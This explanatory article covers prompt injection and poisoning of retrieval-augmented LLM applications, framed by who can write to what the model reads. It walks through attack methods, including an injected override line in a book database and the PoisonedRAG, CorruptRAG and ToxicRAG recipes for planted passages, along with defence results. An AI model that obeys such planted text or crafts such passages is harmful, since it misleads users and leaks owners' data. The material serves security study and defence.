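# Who Can Write to What a Language Model Application Reads: Attack Surface, Prompt Injection and the Order of Defences

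## How can text that an application reads give it orders?

A large language model is a program that continues a piece of text. It produces one token (a word or fragment of a word) at a time, choosing each by how well it fits all the text before it. Applications built on such models include customer-service assistants, search tools, and programs that sort and answer email. In each of these, ordinary software assembles a text called the prompt, passes it to the model, and uses the result, for example by showing it to a user or sending it as an email.

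Prompt injection, a term that dates from 2022, is an attack on the step where an application assembles the prompt. An attacker gets their own text into the prompt, and the model follows it instead of the developer's or user's instructions. The attacker often doesn't need to break into anything, because the application collects the text itself. Attackers differ considerably in which of the application's sources they can write to, but the mechanism is the same for all of them.

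### What goes into a prompt

Suppose an application answers questions about people's taste in books, and a user asks what Sonia Young likes to read. The model receives much more than that question. The developer's instructions, or system prompt, usually come first and describe the job and the tone. Earlier turns of the conversation follow, because the model retains nothing between calls. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), gives the example of a user who asks a financial assistant for a company's net income and then for "their operating cash flow". The word "their" is clear only if the prompt also includes the first question. Many applications also add memory, which is notes the software saved in earlier sessions, and passages from a collection of documents.

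When a model can call tools, the application runs it in a loop. OpenAI's documentation for its open-weight gpt-oss models uses the example of a question about the weather in San Francisco. The developer's part of the prompt lists the functions the model may call. The model writes a line of reasoning and then a request for the weather function. The application runs the function, appends the result (sunny, 20 degrees) to the text so far, and runs the model again on all of it. If the function had fetched a web page, the application would have added the page's text in the same place.

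The model receives a single sequence of tokens. Special markers in the sequence show where each message starts and stops, and label it with a role: system, developer, user, assistant or tool. OpenAI ranks these roles, with system messages at the top and tool output at the bottom, and the model is supposed to follow the higher-ranked message when instructions conflict.

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) supplies the passages from the document collection. It searches the collection, called the corpus, for passages relevant to a question and adds them to the prompt. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) joined a language model to a searchable outside memory in this way, partly because the knowledge in a model's parameters is hard to update and trace to a source.

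In the common form of RAG, the software first cuts the documents into passages and runs each one through an embedding model, which turns text into a long list of numbers. The model is trained to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings, so each list works like a position on a map with hundreds of dimensions instead of two. When a question comes in, the software computes its position, finds the nearest passages, and copies their text into the prompt. The passage "Sonia Young liked Sherlock Holmes" is close to a question about what Sonia Young reads, even though they share few words besides her name.

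This search measures only how close a passage is to the question. A false passage on the right subject can be as close as a true one, whoever wrote it. An attacker who can add to the corpus therefore has to write text that resembles the questions users will ask and get the model to act on it once it is in the prompt.

### Why the labels do not hold

The role labels do not reliably make the second problem hard, because inside a language model they are just more tokens, which influence what comes next as every other token does. A conventional program would enforce the labels with separate machinery, but a language model has no separate mechanism to stop a low-ranked message from having the larger influence. Developers try to make up for this in training, and OpenAI reports that models trained to rank instructions by trust level are better at resisting injections in tool output.

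Researchers can measure how much the labels matter, at least in open models. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, examined four, including the two gpt-oss models. They wrapped the same stretches of ordinary web text in each of five role labels and trained a simple classifier to tell from the model's internal activity which label surrounded a given token. Because the wording was identical under every label, the classifier could learn only from the label's effect on that activity. They then presented users' messages from 200 real conversations as if they were tool output. Depending on the model, the classifier gave "user" an average probability of 76 to 88 per cent, and "tool" never more than 20. If the label alone determined the result, the classifier should have identified almost all of this text as tool output.

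On this account, a model infers who is speaking mostly from how the text sounds, so a command written in a user's manner carries some of the user's authority, even inside a web page. The model's internal reading of who is speaking also correlates with its behaviour. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent (a model that acts through tools) send out a private file, the researchers kept the command fixed and varied only the framing around it. The attempts that registered least as user text succeeded 2 per cent of the time, and those that registered most succeeded 70 per cent of the time. The four models have between 20 and 120 billion parameters, and the researchers leave larger ones to future work, so it's unclear how far the figures carry over to the biggest commercial systems.

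### One hostile line in a list of books

The book application comes from *Mitigating Stored Prompt Injection Attacks Against LLM Applications*, an NVIDIA guide for developers. Its database is a list of people and the books they liked. Jeremy Waters enjoyed *Moby Dick* and *Anne of Green Gables*, Maria Mayer liked *Oliver Twist* and two other books, and Sonia Young liked *Sherlock Holmes*. People add their own preferences through a web form.

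An attacker also fills in the form, but opens the entry with a question about which books "they" enjoy instead of giving a real preference. The attacker then tells the reader to disregard all other evidence and instructions, claims that the other information is out of date, and names *The Divine Comedy* as everyone's favourite. Later, a different person asks what Sonia Young enjoys. The search returns her true entry and also the attacker's, probably because its opening question closely resembles the user's. The software pastes both entries into the prompt as citations, and the application answers that she enjoys *The Divine Comedy*.

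The database and the prompt both contained the correct record, and the user did nothing careless. The attacker took no part in the conversation and did not have to break into the database, because the form accepts free text from anyone. NVIDIA points out that an attacker could also leave such text in wikis or code repositories and wait for an application to scrape it.

NVIDIA's example is an illustration, not an experiment, and a line this blunt would fail against many current models. When Ye and colleagues hid a plain fake command in a web page that an agent had to summarise, most models obeyed it in 0 to 2 per cent of attempts, though one of the smaller models obeyed in 26 per cent. When the hidden text imitated the model's own reasoning, the rate rose to between 56 and 70 per cent on all the models in that test. OpenAI similarly reports in *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection*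 (2026) that the most effective attacks it sees in practice look less like simple overrides and more like social engineering, the manipulation of people through plausible stories. The wording of NVIDIA's example is therefore dated, but text can still enter the prompt by the same route.

### Three attacks on the same application

Small changes to the book example separate three attacks that people often run together.

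In **user-input injection**, also called direct prompt injection, the attacker types the hostile text into the application's input. For example, someone asks the book application a question, adds an order to ignore its instructions, and gets an answer the developer didn't intend. NIST calls an attack direct when the attacker is the system's primary user. In a simple application, only the person who asked sees the altered answer. If the model can call tools or query a database, the damage can spread further.

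**Indirect prompt injection** places hostile text in content that the application reads while serving someone else. The *Divine Comedy* entry is an example, because the model read it as retrieved data while answering another person. It can look like user input because the attacker typed it into one of the application's forms. In NIST's terms, this attacker needs control over a resource that the model will take in, but doesn't need to be able to query the model.

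**Corpus poisoning** means planting texts in a corpus so that the search retrieves them and they change the answer. The planted text can contain instructions, which makes the attack an indirect prompt injection as well, as with the *Divine Comedy* entry, but it doesn't have to. If the attacker had entered only "Sonia Young liked *The Divine Comedy*", the search would have found the line and the model would have reported it, with every component working as designed. The harm is slight with books, but NVIDIA gives a medical example in which somebody plants passages with invented side effects for a drug or recommendations for dangerous doses, and the application passes them on to patients in its usual tone.

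A model that could tell instructions from data perfectly would ignore the command in the attacker's original entry, but it would still repeat the lie about Sonia Young, because a false claim can mislead without being mistaken for an instruction. Catching the lie requires judging whether the claim is true, or at least whether its author is reliable.

### How indirect injection came to notice

Until early 2023, most work on prompt injection assumed that the attacker and the user were the same person. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) dropped that assumption and introduced the term "indirect prompt injection". They argued that retrieval blurs the line between data and instructions, so anyone who can place text where an application will find it can steer the application remotely.

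The researchers tested this on mock applications they had built on OpenAI's models, which could search, open web pages, read and send email, look up contacts and store notes. They also tested it on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, which could read whatever page the user had open in the browser. They put instructions in a comment in the page's code, where a human reader wouldn't see them, and the assistant followed them. Bing Chat blocked some requests when a user typed them but not when they came from a page, and in most cases the injected instructions stayed in effect for the rest of the session. In one of the mock applications, the model saved part of the hostile text to its stored notes. After the researchers reset it, it behaved normally until a user asked it to look up the last conversation, and then the instructions took effect again.

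These demonstrations reported no success rates. They used models that are now more than three years old, and the mock applications received content that the researchers had prepared. Injections against a code-completion tool lost much of their effect inside larger programs. The work did establish that the attack is possible without access to the victim's session. Greshake and colleagues likened a model processing untrusted text to a computer running untrusted code, a long-standing danger in computer security.

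### Why the comparison with SQL injection misleads

Most people compare prompt injection to an older attack, SQL injection. SQL is the language programs use to send commands to databases. If a website pastes a visitor's input into a database command without checking it, a visitor who types a fragment of SQL can read or change the data. NIST calls the two flaws similar because both involve data and instructions travelling in one channel. NVIDIA advises developers to sanitise incoming text just as they would against SQL injection.

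The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* in December 2025. In it, David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, objects to comparing the two attacks. He considers the comparison dangerous because it suggests that the cure for SQL injection would also work for prompt injection. That cure is the parameterised query, in which the program sends the database a command with blanks in it and supplies the visitor's input separately, so the database can only treat that input as a value, whatever it contains. This works because a database engine handles commands and values differently. A language model doesn't, because in David C's words "there is only ever 'next token'". He gives the example of a recruiter's system that asks a model to score CVs, where an applicant has hidden a line telling it to approve the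 application. The system has no way to give the model that CV purely as material to score. Filters for known bad phrases don't help much, because an attacker can rephrase the same order endlessly.

The three sources disagree less than it seems. NIST describes a cause, and David C accepts the resemblance on first impression but objects to carrying the remedy over. NVIDIA's advice makes sense for its own example, where a field that accepts only a short, recognisable book title leaves little room for an order. The advice doesn't work for emails or reports, which can't be reduced to a fixed format without losing what makes them useful. For those, NVIDIA tells developers to weigh the risk of letting "anyone who has ever had write access" address the model directly.

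David C proposes to treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that an attacker tricks into using rights the attacker lacks. The term comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, which describes a compiler (a program that translates source code) at the computing company Tymshare. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory, which held its usage statistics and also the company's billing records. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing records were lost. Hardy explains that the compiler had authority from two sources, its own licence and the user's request, and had no way to keep them separate.

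An email assistant is in much the same position as Hardy's compiler. It has its owner's permission to read and send mail, and it also reads text from strangers. Hardy could fix his compiler by requiring anyone who names a file to also supply the right to write to it, which the user in the story did not have for the billing records. David C claims that nobody can make the equivalent fix inside a language model, because the model has no reliable record of whose authority each sentence carries.

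David C is firmer about present models than about future ones, for which he says only that there is a "good chance" that prompt injection will never have a proper fix. Ye and colleagues, whose measurements support his view of current models, list as an open question whether better design and training could give models a clean internal separation between roles. Until someone shows that this is possible, David C advises assuming that some injections will succeed, limiting what they can do, and keeping language models out of systems that can't tolerate the remaining risk. He says a successful injection could do whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the tools that the model can call. In the book application, the result would be a wrong title, while in an email assistant the attacker could reach the owner's whole mailbox.

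## Who can write to what the application reads?

David C advises limiting the damage from an injection, which is easier for a developer who knows whose text might cause one. In the book application, anyone who filled in the web form could. Most applications read from several sources, each with its own authors.

In *Practical LLM Security*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference, Harang (2024) gave a rule that covers all of them: "An attacker is anyone who can get their content into an LLM prompt." Rich Harang is a security architect at NVIDIA, and the teams he works with had by then helped test and secure dozens of applications built on language models.

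Under Harang's rule, a person who has never seen an application's login page can still be an attacker if the application collects something they wrote, whereas a more traditional analysis might start by asking who could get past that page. He therefore warned that retrieval and tools "massively expand the set of potential attackers", and told developers to ask of all external data who else can provide input. These attackers are only "potential" because the rule concerns opportunity, and nearly everyone who can write to a wiki or send an email has no wish to attack anything.

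### Counting the writers

The people who meet Harang's definition are the application's reachable writers, meaning everyone whose text can end up in the model's prompt, directly or through copying and ingestion (the automatic loading of text into a corpus). To find them, a developer lists every source that feeds the prompt and who can add or change text in each, then checks where each source gets its own text. If software copies pages into the corpus from a shared drive, the list should include everyone who can write to the drive or to anything that feeds it.

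In symbols, let W(s) be the people who can write directly to a source s, and let F(s) be the places from which software copies text into s. The full group of writers for that source is then

R(s) = W(s) ∪ R(t₁) ∪ R(t₂) ∪ …, for every place t in F(s),

and the application's reachable writers are the union of R(s) over all its sources. Because this is a union, a person who can write to three sources counts once, and adding a source can never make the group smaller. It also means that locking down one source removes only the people who have no other way in.

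An application rarely reads only its document collection. Lynch and Harang's *From Prompts to Pwns* (2025) includes a diagram of a model's inputs, which they call incomplete. It shows web pages, tool outputs, tool descriptions, conversation history, memory from earlier sessions, and work handed over by other agents. Outsiders can write to some of these indirectly. For example, the model writes the notes in its memory, but it may do so after reading a stranger's web page, as happened in one of Greshake and colleagues' mock applications. Lynch and Harang's rule for such cases is "once tainted, always untrusted".

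### A ladder of writers

Writers can be ranked by how hard it is to become one. The hardest group to join is the administrators, who run the application or its database. There are few of them, and they can usually change any text in the system. Next come appointed editors, such as the staff who maintain an official handbook, then all employees, then customers with accounts. The last group is anyone at all, because anyone can publish a web page, post a public review or send the organisation an email. Each group is larger than the one before it, and the organisation knows less about its members.

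The blog post *Your RAG Corpus Trust Boundary Is Whoever Can Write to Its Sources* (tianpan.co) matches common sources to these groups: employees can write to an internal wiki, customers to a ticket queue, and anyone on the internet to a public review feed. It advises developers to plan for the most hostile writer in each group rather than the average one. This is sensible because a single hostile author can be enough for an attack to succeed. The next section covers how often planted texts succeed.

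However, the same type of source can be on different rungs depending on its settings. Zendesk makes widely used ticketing software, and its support page *Can the help center remain publicly accessible* describes one option that allows only registered, signed-in users to submit tickets and another that lets anyone submit them anonymously. The software company GitLab publishes its own configuration, and its *End users* page shows that it has enabled the setting that lets anybody submit tickets. That is a reasonable choice for a support desk, which wants to hear from people who can't log in. If a language model later reads those tickets, the setting also determines who can write to its prompt.

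### One assistant, four groups of writers

A hypothetical company with 2,000 employees and 50,000 customers builds an assistant to answer employees' questions. At first the assistant searches only the HR handbook. Three editors maintain the handbook and also administer the system. The assistant proves popular, so the company connects the staff wiki, then the support tickets, and finally each employee's inbox.

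| What the assistant searches | Who gains write access | Reachable writers |
|---|---|---|
| HR handbook | 3 editors | 3 |
| Handbook and staff wiki | All 2,000 employees, including the editors | 2,000 |
| Handbook, wiki and support tickets | 50,000 customers | 52,000 |
| All of these and employees' inboxes | Anyone who can send an email | Everyone |

These counts hold if only account holders can file tickets and no employee is also a customer. They exclude the person asking the question, who always writes part of the prompt.

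Suppose an employee asks how many weeks of parental leave the company offers. In the first version, only the three editors could have planted a false answer. In the third, a customer could file a ticket that reads like a paragraph on parental leave, and the search might return it next to the real policy. The model and system prompt are the same in every version, so a security test of the model alone would produce much the same result after each expansion as it did before the launch.

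The table shows how many people have the opportunity to attack, but the risk of an attack doesn't rise in proportion to that number. Most customers have no reason to care about the company's leave policy, whereas a disgruntled employee knows which answers matter and how colleagues phrase their questions. The last row covers the most people, and it also differs from the others because the company can't list everyone who might send an email. It can list its 52,000 account holders and close the account of anyone who misbehaves.

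Users of the same assistant can also be exposed to different writers. A hostile ticket could turn up in an answer to any of the 2,000 employees, but if the assistant searches each inbox only for its owner, a hostile email can affect only the person who received it. This limits the damage but makes the attack harder to notice, because colleagues who ask the same question get a normal answer.

### Writers who are not on the organisation chart

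A company that uses job descriptions to count the people who can write to what its application reads will usually undercount them. *RAG security*, a consultant's guide (Schneider, 2026), describes teams that spend hours on defences against hostile questions and then approve loading documents because "that's all internal data". Documents stored on a company's own systems can still have authors whom nobody at the company chose.

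Harang presented a case of this kind, in which the attacker silently shared a malicious Google document with the victim. Sharing a document gives the recipient permission to read it. If an assistant searches everything its user is allowed to read, the document becomes part of that user's corpus, even if the user has never opened it. This gives the attacker write access to the corpus, although nobody at the victim's organisation granted it.

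In August 2024, security researchers disclosed a comparable weakness in Slack AI, the assistant in the workplace chat service Slack. As Schneider explains, the assistant drew on messages in a workspace's public channels whether or not the user had joined them. A message in one channel could therefore influence an answer to someone who had never seen that channel. The attacker needed an existing account in the same workspace, so only its members, not anyone on the internet, could write to what the assistant read. Slack released a patch on the day it acknowledged the problem and reported no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data.

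People who used to have access are also easy to miss. When an employee leaves, the company closes their account so they can't write anything new, but their old pages stay in the wiki and the assistant still searches them. If 300 people leave the invented company each year and it replaces them all, then after five years the wiki may contain text from 3,500 people, although only 2,000 have accounts. A former employee can't change a planted page to get around a new defence, but the page can still influence answers until somebody finds or deletes it.

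The largest errors probably come from software that copies text between systems. Zendesk handles customer messages, and development teams track their work in Jira. Willison (2025), in *When a Jira Ticket Can Steal Your Secrets*, points out that companies often connect the two, so that an incoming support email automatically becomes a Jira ticket. He was commenting on an attack on Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent that developers can allow to read Jira tickets. In the attack, described in Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer*, security researchers showed that a malicious ticket could make Cursor send out secrets from the developer's files.

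A company that looked only at Jira would probably put it on the employees' rung, since staff log in to use it. But once support emails feed into Jira, anyone who can email the support address can write to it. Waizel, Attiya and Bamberger (2025) describe the same mistake more generally in *PoC Attack Targeting Atlassian's Model Context Protocol (MCP)*. They write that most organisations assume a clear boundary between the outsiders who submit tickets and the insiders who handle them with privileged access. That boundary can break when an insider asks an AI tool to summarise a ticket. The three work for Cato Networks, which sells security products, but any company can easily check the boundary in its own set-up.

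Such mistakes are easy to make because a developer can control all the software and still not control the text it reads. The blog post at tianpan.co distinguishes people who can modify the ingestion code, the embedding model or the database from people who can write to the underlying sources, and notes that system diagrams usually show only the software. In such a diagram, a review feed looks just like a set of internal documents. *DenialRAG* (2026), a study of corpus poisoning, makes the same distinction in its threat model. The company running the application controls the search, the model and the system prompt, but the corpus may receive content from editors, indexers, third-party documents and internal contributors. Copying can make the problem worse, because if the pipeline doesn't preserve each text's provenance (the record of where it came from and who wrote it), a customer's sentence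 and a manager's sentence look the same once they are in the corpus.

### Too much write access and too much read access

*Practical LLM Security Advice from the NVIDIA AI Red Team* (October 2025) summarises what NVIDIA's red team, a group that attacks systems to find their weaknesses, most often found in applications before their release. One of the serious weaknesses was broad write access to the data that a RAG application searches. For example, if an assistant searches a user's email, anyone who knows this can send the user a message and have its contents included in the search results. The team says such an attack can be targeted so narrowly that it becomes extremely difficult to detect. It is often an early step in a longer attack, which may end with false answers on one topic or the theft of the user's documents.

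The team also reports that this weakness is hard to remove because doing so often damages the function people want. An assistant that summarises the day's email has to read messages from strangers, since they make up much of the inbox. The developer can narrow what each search covers or add protection elsewhere in the application, but blocking everything strangers write would remove the feature. The report gives no counts, so we can't tell what rate "commonly" implies. It describes systems that one company's team reviewed, but the team has assessed dozens, which is enough to show that the problem isn't confined to research papers.

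NVIDIA lists excessive read access as a separate problem, in which the assistant shows users documents they shouldn't be able to see. The report gives three common reasons. Someone may have set the permissions wrongly in the original system, and the error carries over to the copy. The copy may ignore the original permissions, often because the ingestion software uses a single credential that can read everything. Or the copy's permissions may be out of date, because changes in the original take time to reach it. No attacker has to plant anything. An employee could ask an innocent question about salaries and receive a confidential spreadsheet. Harang said in his talk that this happens because "people are terrible at setting and maintaining permissions" and RAG systems are very good at search.

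The two problems need different fixes. Excessive read access is a mistake that a company can correct without losing anything it wanted, but broad write access is often part of the product. Correcting read access also does little about write access. In the shared-document case, the victim was allowed to read the document, so even a perfect check of read permissions would have let it through. The two problems can also make each other worse, because an attacker's instructions can use whatever the assistant can read for the victim.

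### Where published threat models put write access

Several published lists classify attackers, and they differ in how much they emphasize write access. NIST classifies attackers by four capabilities: control of training data, the ability to send queries, control of resources such as documents and web pages that the model takes in while running, and control of the model. Resource control, which indirect injection requires, is the closest to write access.

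*RAG Security and Privacy* (Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues, 2025) instead classifies attackers by whether they can see inside the model and the search system, and whether they already know some of the training data or documents. This gives four types: unaware observer, aware observer, unaware insider and aware insider. The classification suits attacks that extract private information, where prior knowledge helps the attacker. It is less useful for working out who can plant text. A customer of the invented company who knows nothing about the assistant is an unaware observer, the weakest of the four types, yet can add a document to the assistant's corpus by filing a ticket. The paper does treat poisoning as a threat, but its four types don't depend on whether the attacker can write to the corpus.

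*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) describes seven attacker models. They include an external-content adversary, who controls web pages, emails, tickets or other material that the application may later retrieve, and an insider or operator with privileged access to logs, prompts, data stores or settings. An ordinary employee who edits a wiki page fits neither description neatly, because they are inside the organisation but have no special privileges. Natanzi and Tang say their models are not mutually exclusive, which allows for such overlaps.

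Studies of individual attacks and defences usually assume an answer to this question. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), a survey of the field, considers it realistic to assume an attacker who can insert documents but can't read or delete those already there, as when a corpus draws on public sites such as Wikipedia. *ToxicRAG* (2026) assumes an attacker who can add one document for each targeted question, and leaves open whether any particular deployment would allow this. By contrast, *Highlight & Summarize* (2025) proposes a defence for applications whose owner has inspected every document and found it trustworthy, so that only the users might be hostile. The paper considers this realistic because the owner has full control of the collection.

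Both assumptions can be right, for different applications. The invented company's first assistant, with a handbook and three editors, comes close to the conditions assumed in *Highlight & Summarize*. Its last version is closer to those in *ToxicRAG*, since a stranger can add a text by sending an email. A success rate from an attack study therefore measures how often an attack works once the attacker has write access. The company has to find out for itself how many people have that access in its own deployment.

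### Insiders, outsiders and write access

For indirect injection and corpus poisoning, whether people can write to a data source matters more than whether they are insiders or outsiders. Security teams often begin with the insider/outsider division, which separates people who have legitimate access inside the organisation from those who don't. As the invented assistant shows, both groups can include people with write access and people without it.

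| | With write access | Without write access |
|---|---|---|
| Insider | Any employee, once the assistant searches the staff wiki | An employee other than the three editors, while the assistant searches only the handbook |
| Outsider | A customer, once it searches support tickets; anyone who can send an email, once it searches inboxes | A customer or stranger, while it searches only the handbook and the wiki |

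In this table, write access means being able to put text where the application will read it while serving someone else. People without write access may still be able to type questions into the application, which allows a different set of attacks.

A person's place in the table depends on the application as much as on their job. When the company connects the wiki, 1,997 employees move from the right-hand column to the left without any change in their duties, and most of them probably don't know it. Customers move when the company adds the tickets, and strangers when it adds the inboxes. An inbox is an open channel, a source that outsiders can write to by design. The strangers are unprivileged attackers in the strict sense, because they need no rights beyond those of the general public.

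An employee with a badge and password may have no write access to what the assistant reads. While the assistant searches only the handbook, even an accountant with ten years at the company can't change the text it retrieves. If the company had connected the inboxes first and left out the wiki, a stranger could have put text in front of the assistant on the first day by sending an email.

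## What can one planted document achieve?

Once the company connects its employees' inboxes, a stranger's email enters the assistant's corpus within minutes, but most of a corpus never influences an answer. For each question, the model receives only the few passages that the search selects, and it may not use all of them. The value of write access to an attacker depends on how often the search selects a planted text and the model then uses it. Researchers have been measuring this since 2024, and the number of texts an attacker plants for each question has fallen from five to one.

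### The two conditions

Most of this work builds on an attack by Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*. The attacker chooses a question Q and a wrong answer R, and wants the application to reply R whenever somebody asks Q. A planted text P has to meet two conditions. The retrieval condition is that P must rank among the k passages closest to the question, where k is a small number such as 5. The generation condition is that P must lead the model to answer R. If D is the corpus, the conditions are

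P ∈ Top-k(Q, D ∪ {P}) and LLM(Q, {P}) = R.

The second formula gives the model P as its only evidence, although in practice the prompt will usually contain other passages too. The researchers reason that a text that leads the model to an answer by itself is more likely to do so alongside other passages.

The two conditions can conflict. A copy of the question would rank first in the search but contain no answer, while a persuasive paragraph might rank below the true passages, so the researchers build P from two parts. GPT-4 first writes a passage of about 30 words that supports the wrong answer. The researchers check that a model reading it gives that answer and ask for another version if it doesn't, which takes between one and three attempts on average. They then put the question in front of the passage, because no text is closer to a question than its own wording. A customer who wanted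 the company's assistant to understate parental leave could file a ticket that opens with the question an employee would ask and then states the wrong number of weeks.

Tests with only one of the parts show what each contributes. On Natural Questions, a standard set of questions, planted copies of the question filled the search results but produced the attacker's answer only 3 per cent of the time. When the false passages were planted alone, the search missed about half of them, which held their success rate to 69 per cent. The two parts together succeeded 97 per cent of the time. On another set, HotpotQA, the false passages succeeded every time without the question in front.

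### Five texts among millions

Zou and colleagues ran their main experiment on three question sets. The corpus held 2.7 million Wikipedia passages for Natural Questions, 5.2 million Wikipedia passages for HotpotQA and 8.8 million web passages for MS-MARCO. They took 100 questions with short factual answers from each set and planted five texts per question. With Google's PaLM 2 as the model, the attack success rate (here, the share of questions that received the attacker's answer) was 97 per cent on Natural Questions, 99 on HotpotQA and 91 on MS-MARCO. Seven other models of the time, including GPT-4, gave the attacker's answer in 88 to 98 per cent of cases.

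In the smallest corpus, that amounts to one planted text for every 536,000 genuine ones. The ratio matters little, because a planted text competes only with the passages closest to the question, however many others the corpus contains. In a repeat of the test on a copy of Wikipedia cut into 21 million passages, the success rate was still between 94 and 100 per cent.

The share of the prompt that the attacker controls matters much more. The attacker had planted five passages and the search returned five, so on Natural Questions 96 per cent of the returned passages were planted. The prompt usually contained no true passage. When the search returned more than five passages, it included true ones and the attack succeeded less often. The success rate was also lower, between 52 and 72 per cent, against an agent that wrote its own search queries.

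Zou and colleagues also tried several defences. When they reworded each question before the search, the attack still succeeded 79 to 93 per cent of the time. A filter for unnatural text couldn't catch most planted passages without also discarding many genuine ones, because GPT-4 had written the planted ones fluently. Removing duplicate passages had no effect.

### From five texts to one

Planting five texts for every question takes more effort than planting one and is easier to notice. In *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) therefore limited themselves to one planted text per question, which leaves four of the top five retrieved passages outside the attacker's control. They checked 50 questions from Natural Questions and found that most had fewer than three relevant passages in the top five. Even so, the planted text usually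 has to prevail over at least one true passage.

The CorruptRAG attack keeps the question at the front of the planted text and changes what follows. The attacker states the correct answer, calls it outdated, and claims that newer data supports the false one. Any true passage in the prompt then looks outdated. One version uses a fixed template. In the other, a language model rewrites the template as ordinary prose, so that the falsehood can also affect related questions.

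The researchers tested both versions on the same three question sets with four OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o. One text per question succeeded in 84 to 98 per cent of cases. They also limited PoisonedRAG to one text per question, and it succeeded in 52 to 83 per cent of cases without access to the retriever (the search component). Increasing the number of retrieved passages from 5 to 30 made little difference to CorruptRAG.

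They also tested four defences, with these results on Natural Questions:

- Rewording the question left success rates of 90 and 91 per cent for the two versions.
- A defence that uses added instructions to the model to prevent injection left 92 and 94 per cent.
- A language model that screened texts for attacks caught 95 per cent of planted commands but only 10 per cent of CorruptRAG's texts, and it wrongly flagged 20 per cent of the clean ones.
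- Adding more correct texts to the corpus cut PoisonedRAG from 69 to 14 per cent, but CorruptRAG only to about 80.

The screening result supports the distinction between commands and false claims in the book example. A planted command can work well, and in these tests it often did better than PoisonedRAG's single text. But it looks like a command, whereas CorruptRAG's text resembles the corrections that are common in genuine corpora.

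### What happens when the corpus knows the answer

Some of the same researchers went on to compare 13 poisoning attacks under common conditions. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, used five question sets and made two expanded versions of each by adding further texts that contain the correct answers. The default model was GPT-4o-mini, and the search again returned five passages. The retrieval scores imply that they planted about five texts per question even for CorruptRAG, since a single text could not have scored so high. These are the success rates on Natural Questions, in per cent:

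| Attack | Original corpus | Medium expansion | Large expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 62 | 11 | 3 |
| CorruptRAG, template | 89 | 14 | 0 |
| CorruptRAG, rewritten | 88 | 50 | 20 |

The attacks fail here for two reasons. In the medium expansion, the search almost stopped finding the template texts, because so many true passages were closer to the question. PoisonedRAG's texts still appeared about as often as the rewritten CorruptRAG texts, but they changed the model's answer far less often when true passages were retrieved with them. The rewritten CorruptRAG texts remained the most effective of the three on the large expansions of all five sets, with success rates from 12 to 44 per cent.

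So the size of a corpus offers little protection, but the number of good passages on the particular question can offer a lot. The company's assistant may have little of this protection, because the number of weeks of parental leave may appear in only one paragraph of one handbook, whereas an encyclopaedia may mention a famous fact on dozens of pages. That makes the assistant's case closer to the benchmark's original Natural Questions corpus, where most questions retrieved only one correct passage, than to the expansions.

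The researchers also tested seven defences on the original Natural Questions corpus. Rewording, two ways of making the model reason about its sources, and a filter for unusual text either barely helped or left more than half of the rewritten CorruptRAG attacks successful. A second statistical filter did no better. RobustRAG, which handles the retrieved passages separately before combining the results, cut the attack success rate from 88 to 26 per cent. TrustRAG, which combines filtering with changes to how the model uses the passages, cut it to 4 per cent, though about 30 per cent of the questions still didn't get a correct answer. All ten models in the comparison were vulnerable, but Anthropic's Claude resisted markedly better than the other nine.

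The most recent one-document attack, *ToxicRAG*, dates from September 2026. Its planted document, of up to 220 words, states the accepted answer, describes invented events that overturned it, and names institutions that supposedly endorse the new one. In the paper's example, the document claims that newly catalogued studio contracts led several film archives to reassign a role in the 1995 film *Sense and Sensibility* from Greg Wise to Hugh Grant.

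The researchers used the same three question sets as Zou and colleagues and four small open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Their attack succeeded 86 to 91 per cent of the time on Natural Questions, 74 to 80 per cent on HotpotQA and 61 to 63 per cent on MS-MARCO. On the same models, the rewritten version of CorruptRAG reached 55 to 77 per cent. They left defences to future work.

These figures come from far smaller corpora than one would expect from the names of the question sets. The researchers indexed only 115 to 127 clean passages for Natural Questions, 200 for HotpotQA and 9,139 for MS-MARCO. They put the planted documents for all 100 questions into the same index, so nearly half the corpus in the Natural Questions test was planted. Searches there returned more than two planted documents on average, although the attacker had written only one for each question. On MS-MARCO, which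 had the largest corpus and the lowest success rates, the search returned no planted document for a third of the questions.

The results also vary between runs. When the researchers compared retrievers, a run with nominally the same settings as the main experiment scored 71 per cent on Natural Questions instead of 88. That 17-point gap is wider than ToxicRAG's lead over the best rival attack, which never exceeded 11 percentage points. *ToxicRAG* is therefore further evidence that one document can be enough, but it doesn't establish which one-document attack is strongest. It also provides little evidence about large corpora, although in a separate test with up to 100,000 HotpotQA documents, ToxicRAG was less sensitive to corpus size than CorruptRAG's template.

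### Attacks that don't need the question

The attacks so far require the attacker to anticipate a particular question, but Phantom, which Chaudhari and colleagues introduced in 2024, requires only a topic. The attacker chooses a trigger, such as a company's name, and adjusts the wording of a planted text by computer search until questions containing the trigger retrieve it and other questions don't. The text can carry a command, for example to refuse to answer. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* classes this as a backdoor, an attack that stays dormant until a trigger appears. Someone who tests the application only with questions that lack the trigger would see nothing wrong.

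Phantom requires more technical knowledge than PoisonedRAG, because the attacker needs the retriever's internal parameters to calculate where a text will rank. According to *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, the attacker also needs the parameters of the answering model, but the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues lists only the retriever. In that benchmark, Phantom scored 0 per cent on all five original question sets, well below its inventors' results, although the researchers say they implemented it faithfully. A related attack, AgentPoison, reached 99 per cent on Natural Questions but fell to 5 per cent on the medium expansion. Trigger attacks can therefore work, but Phantom's reliability is in dispute.

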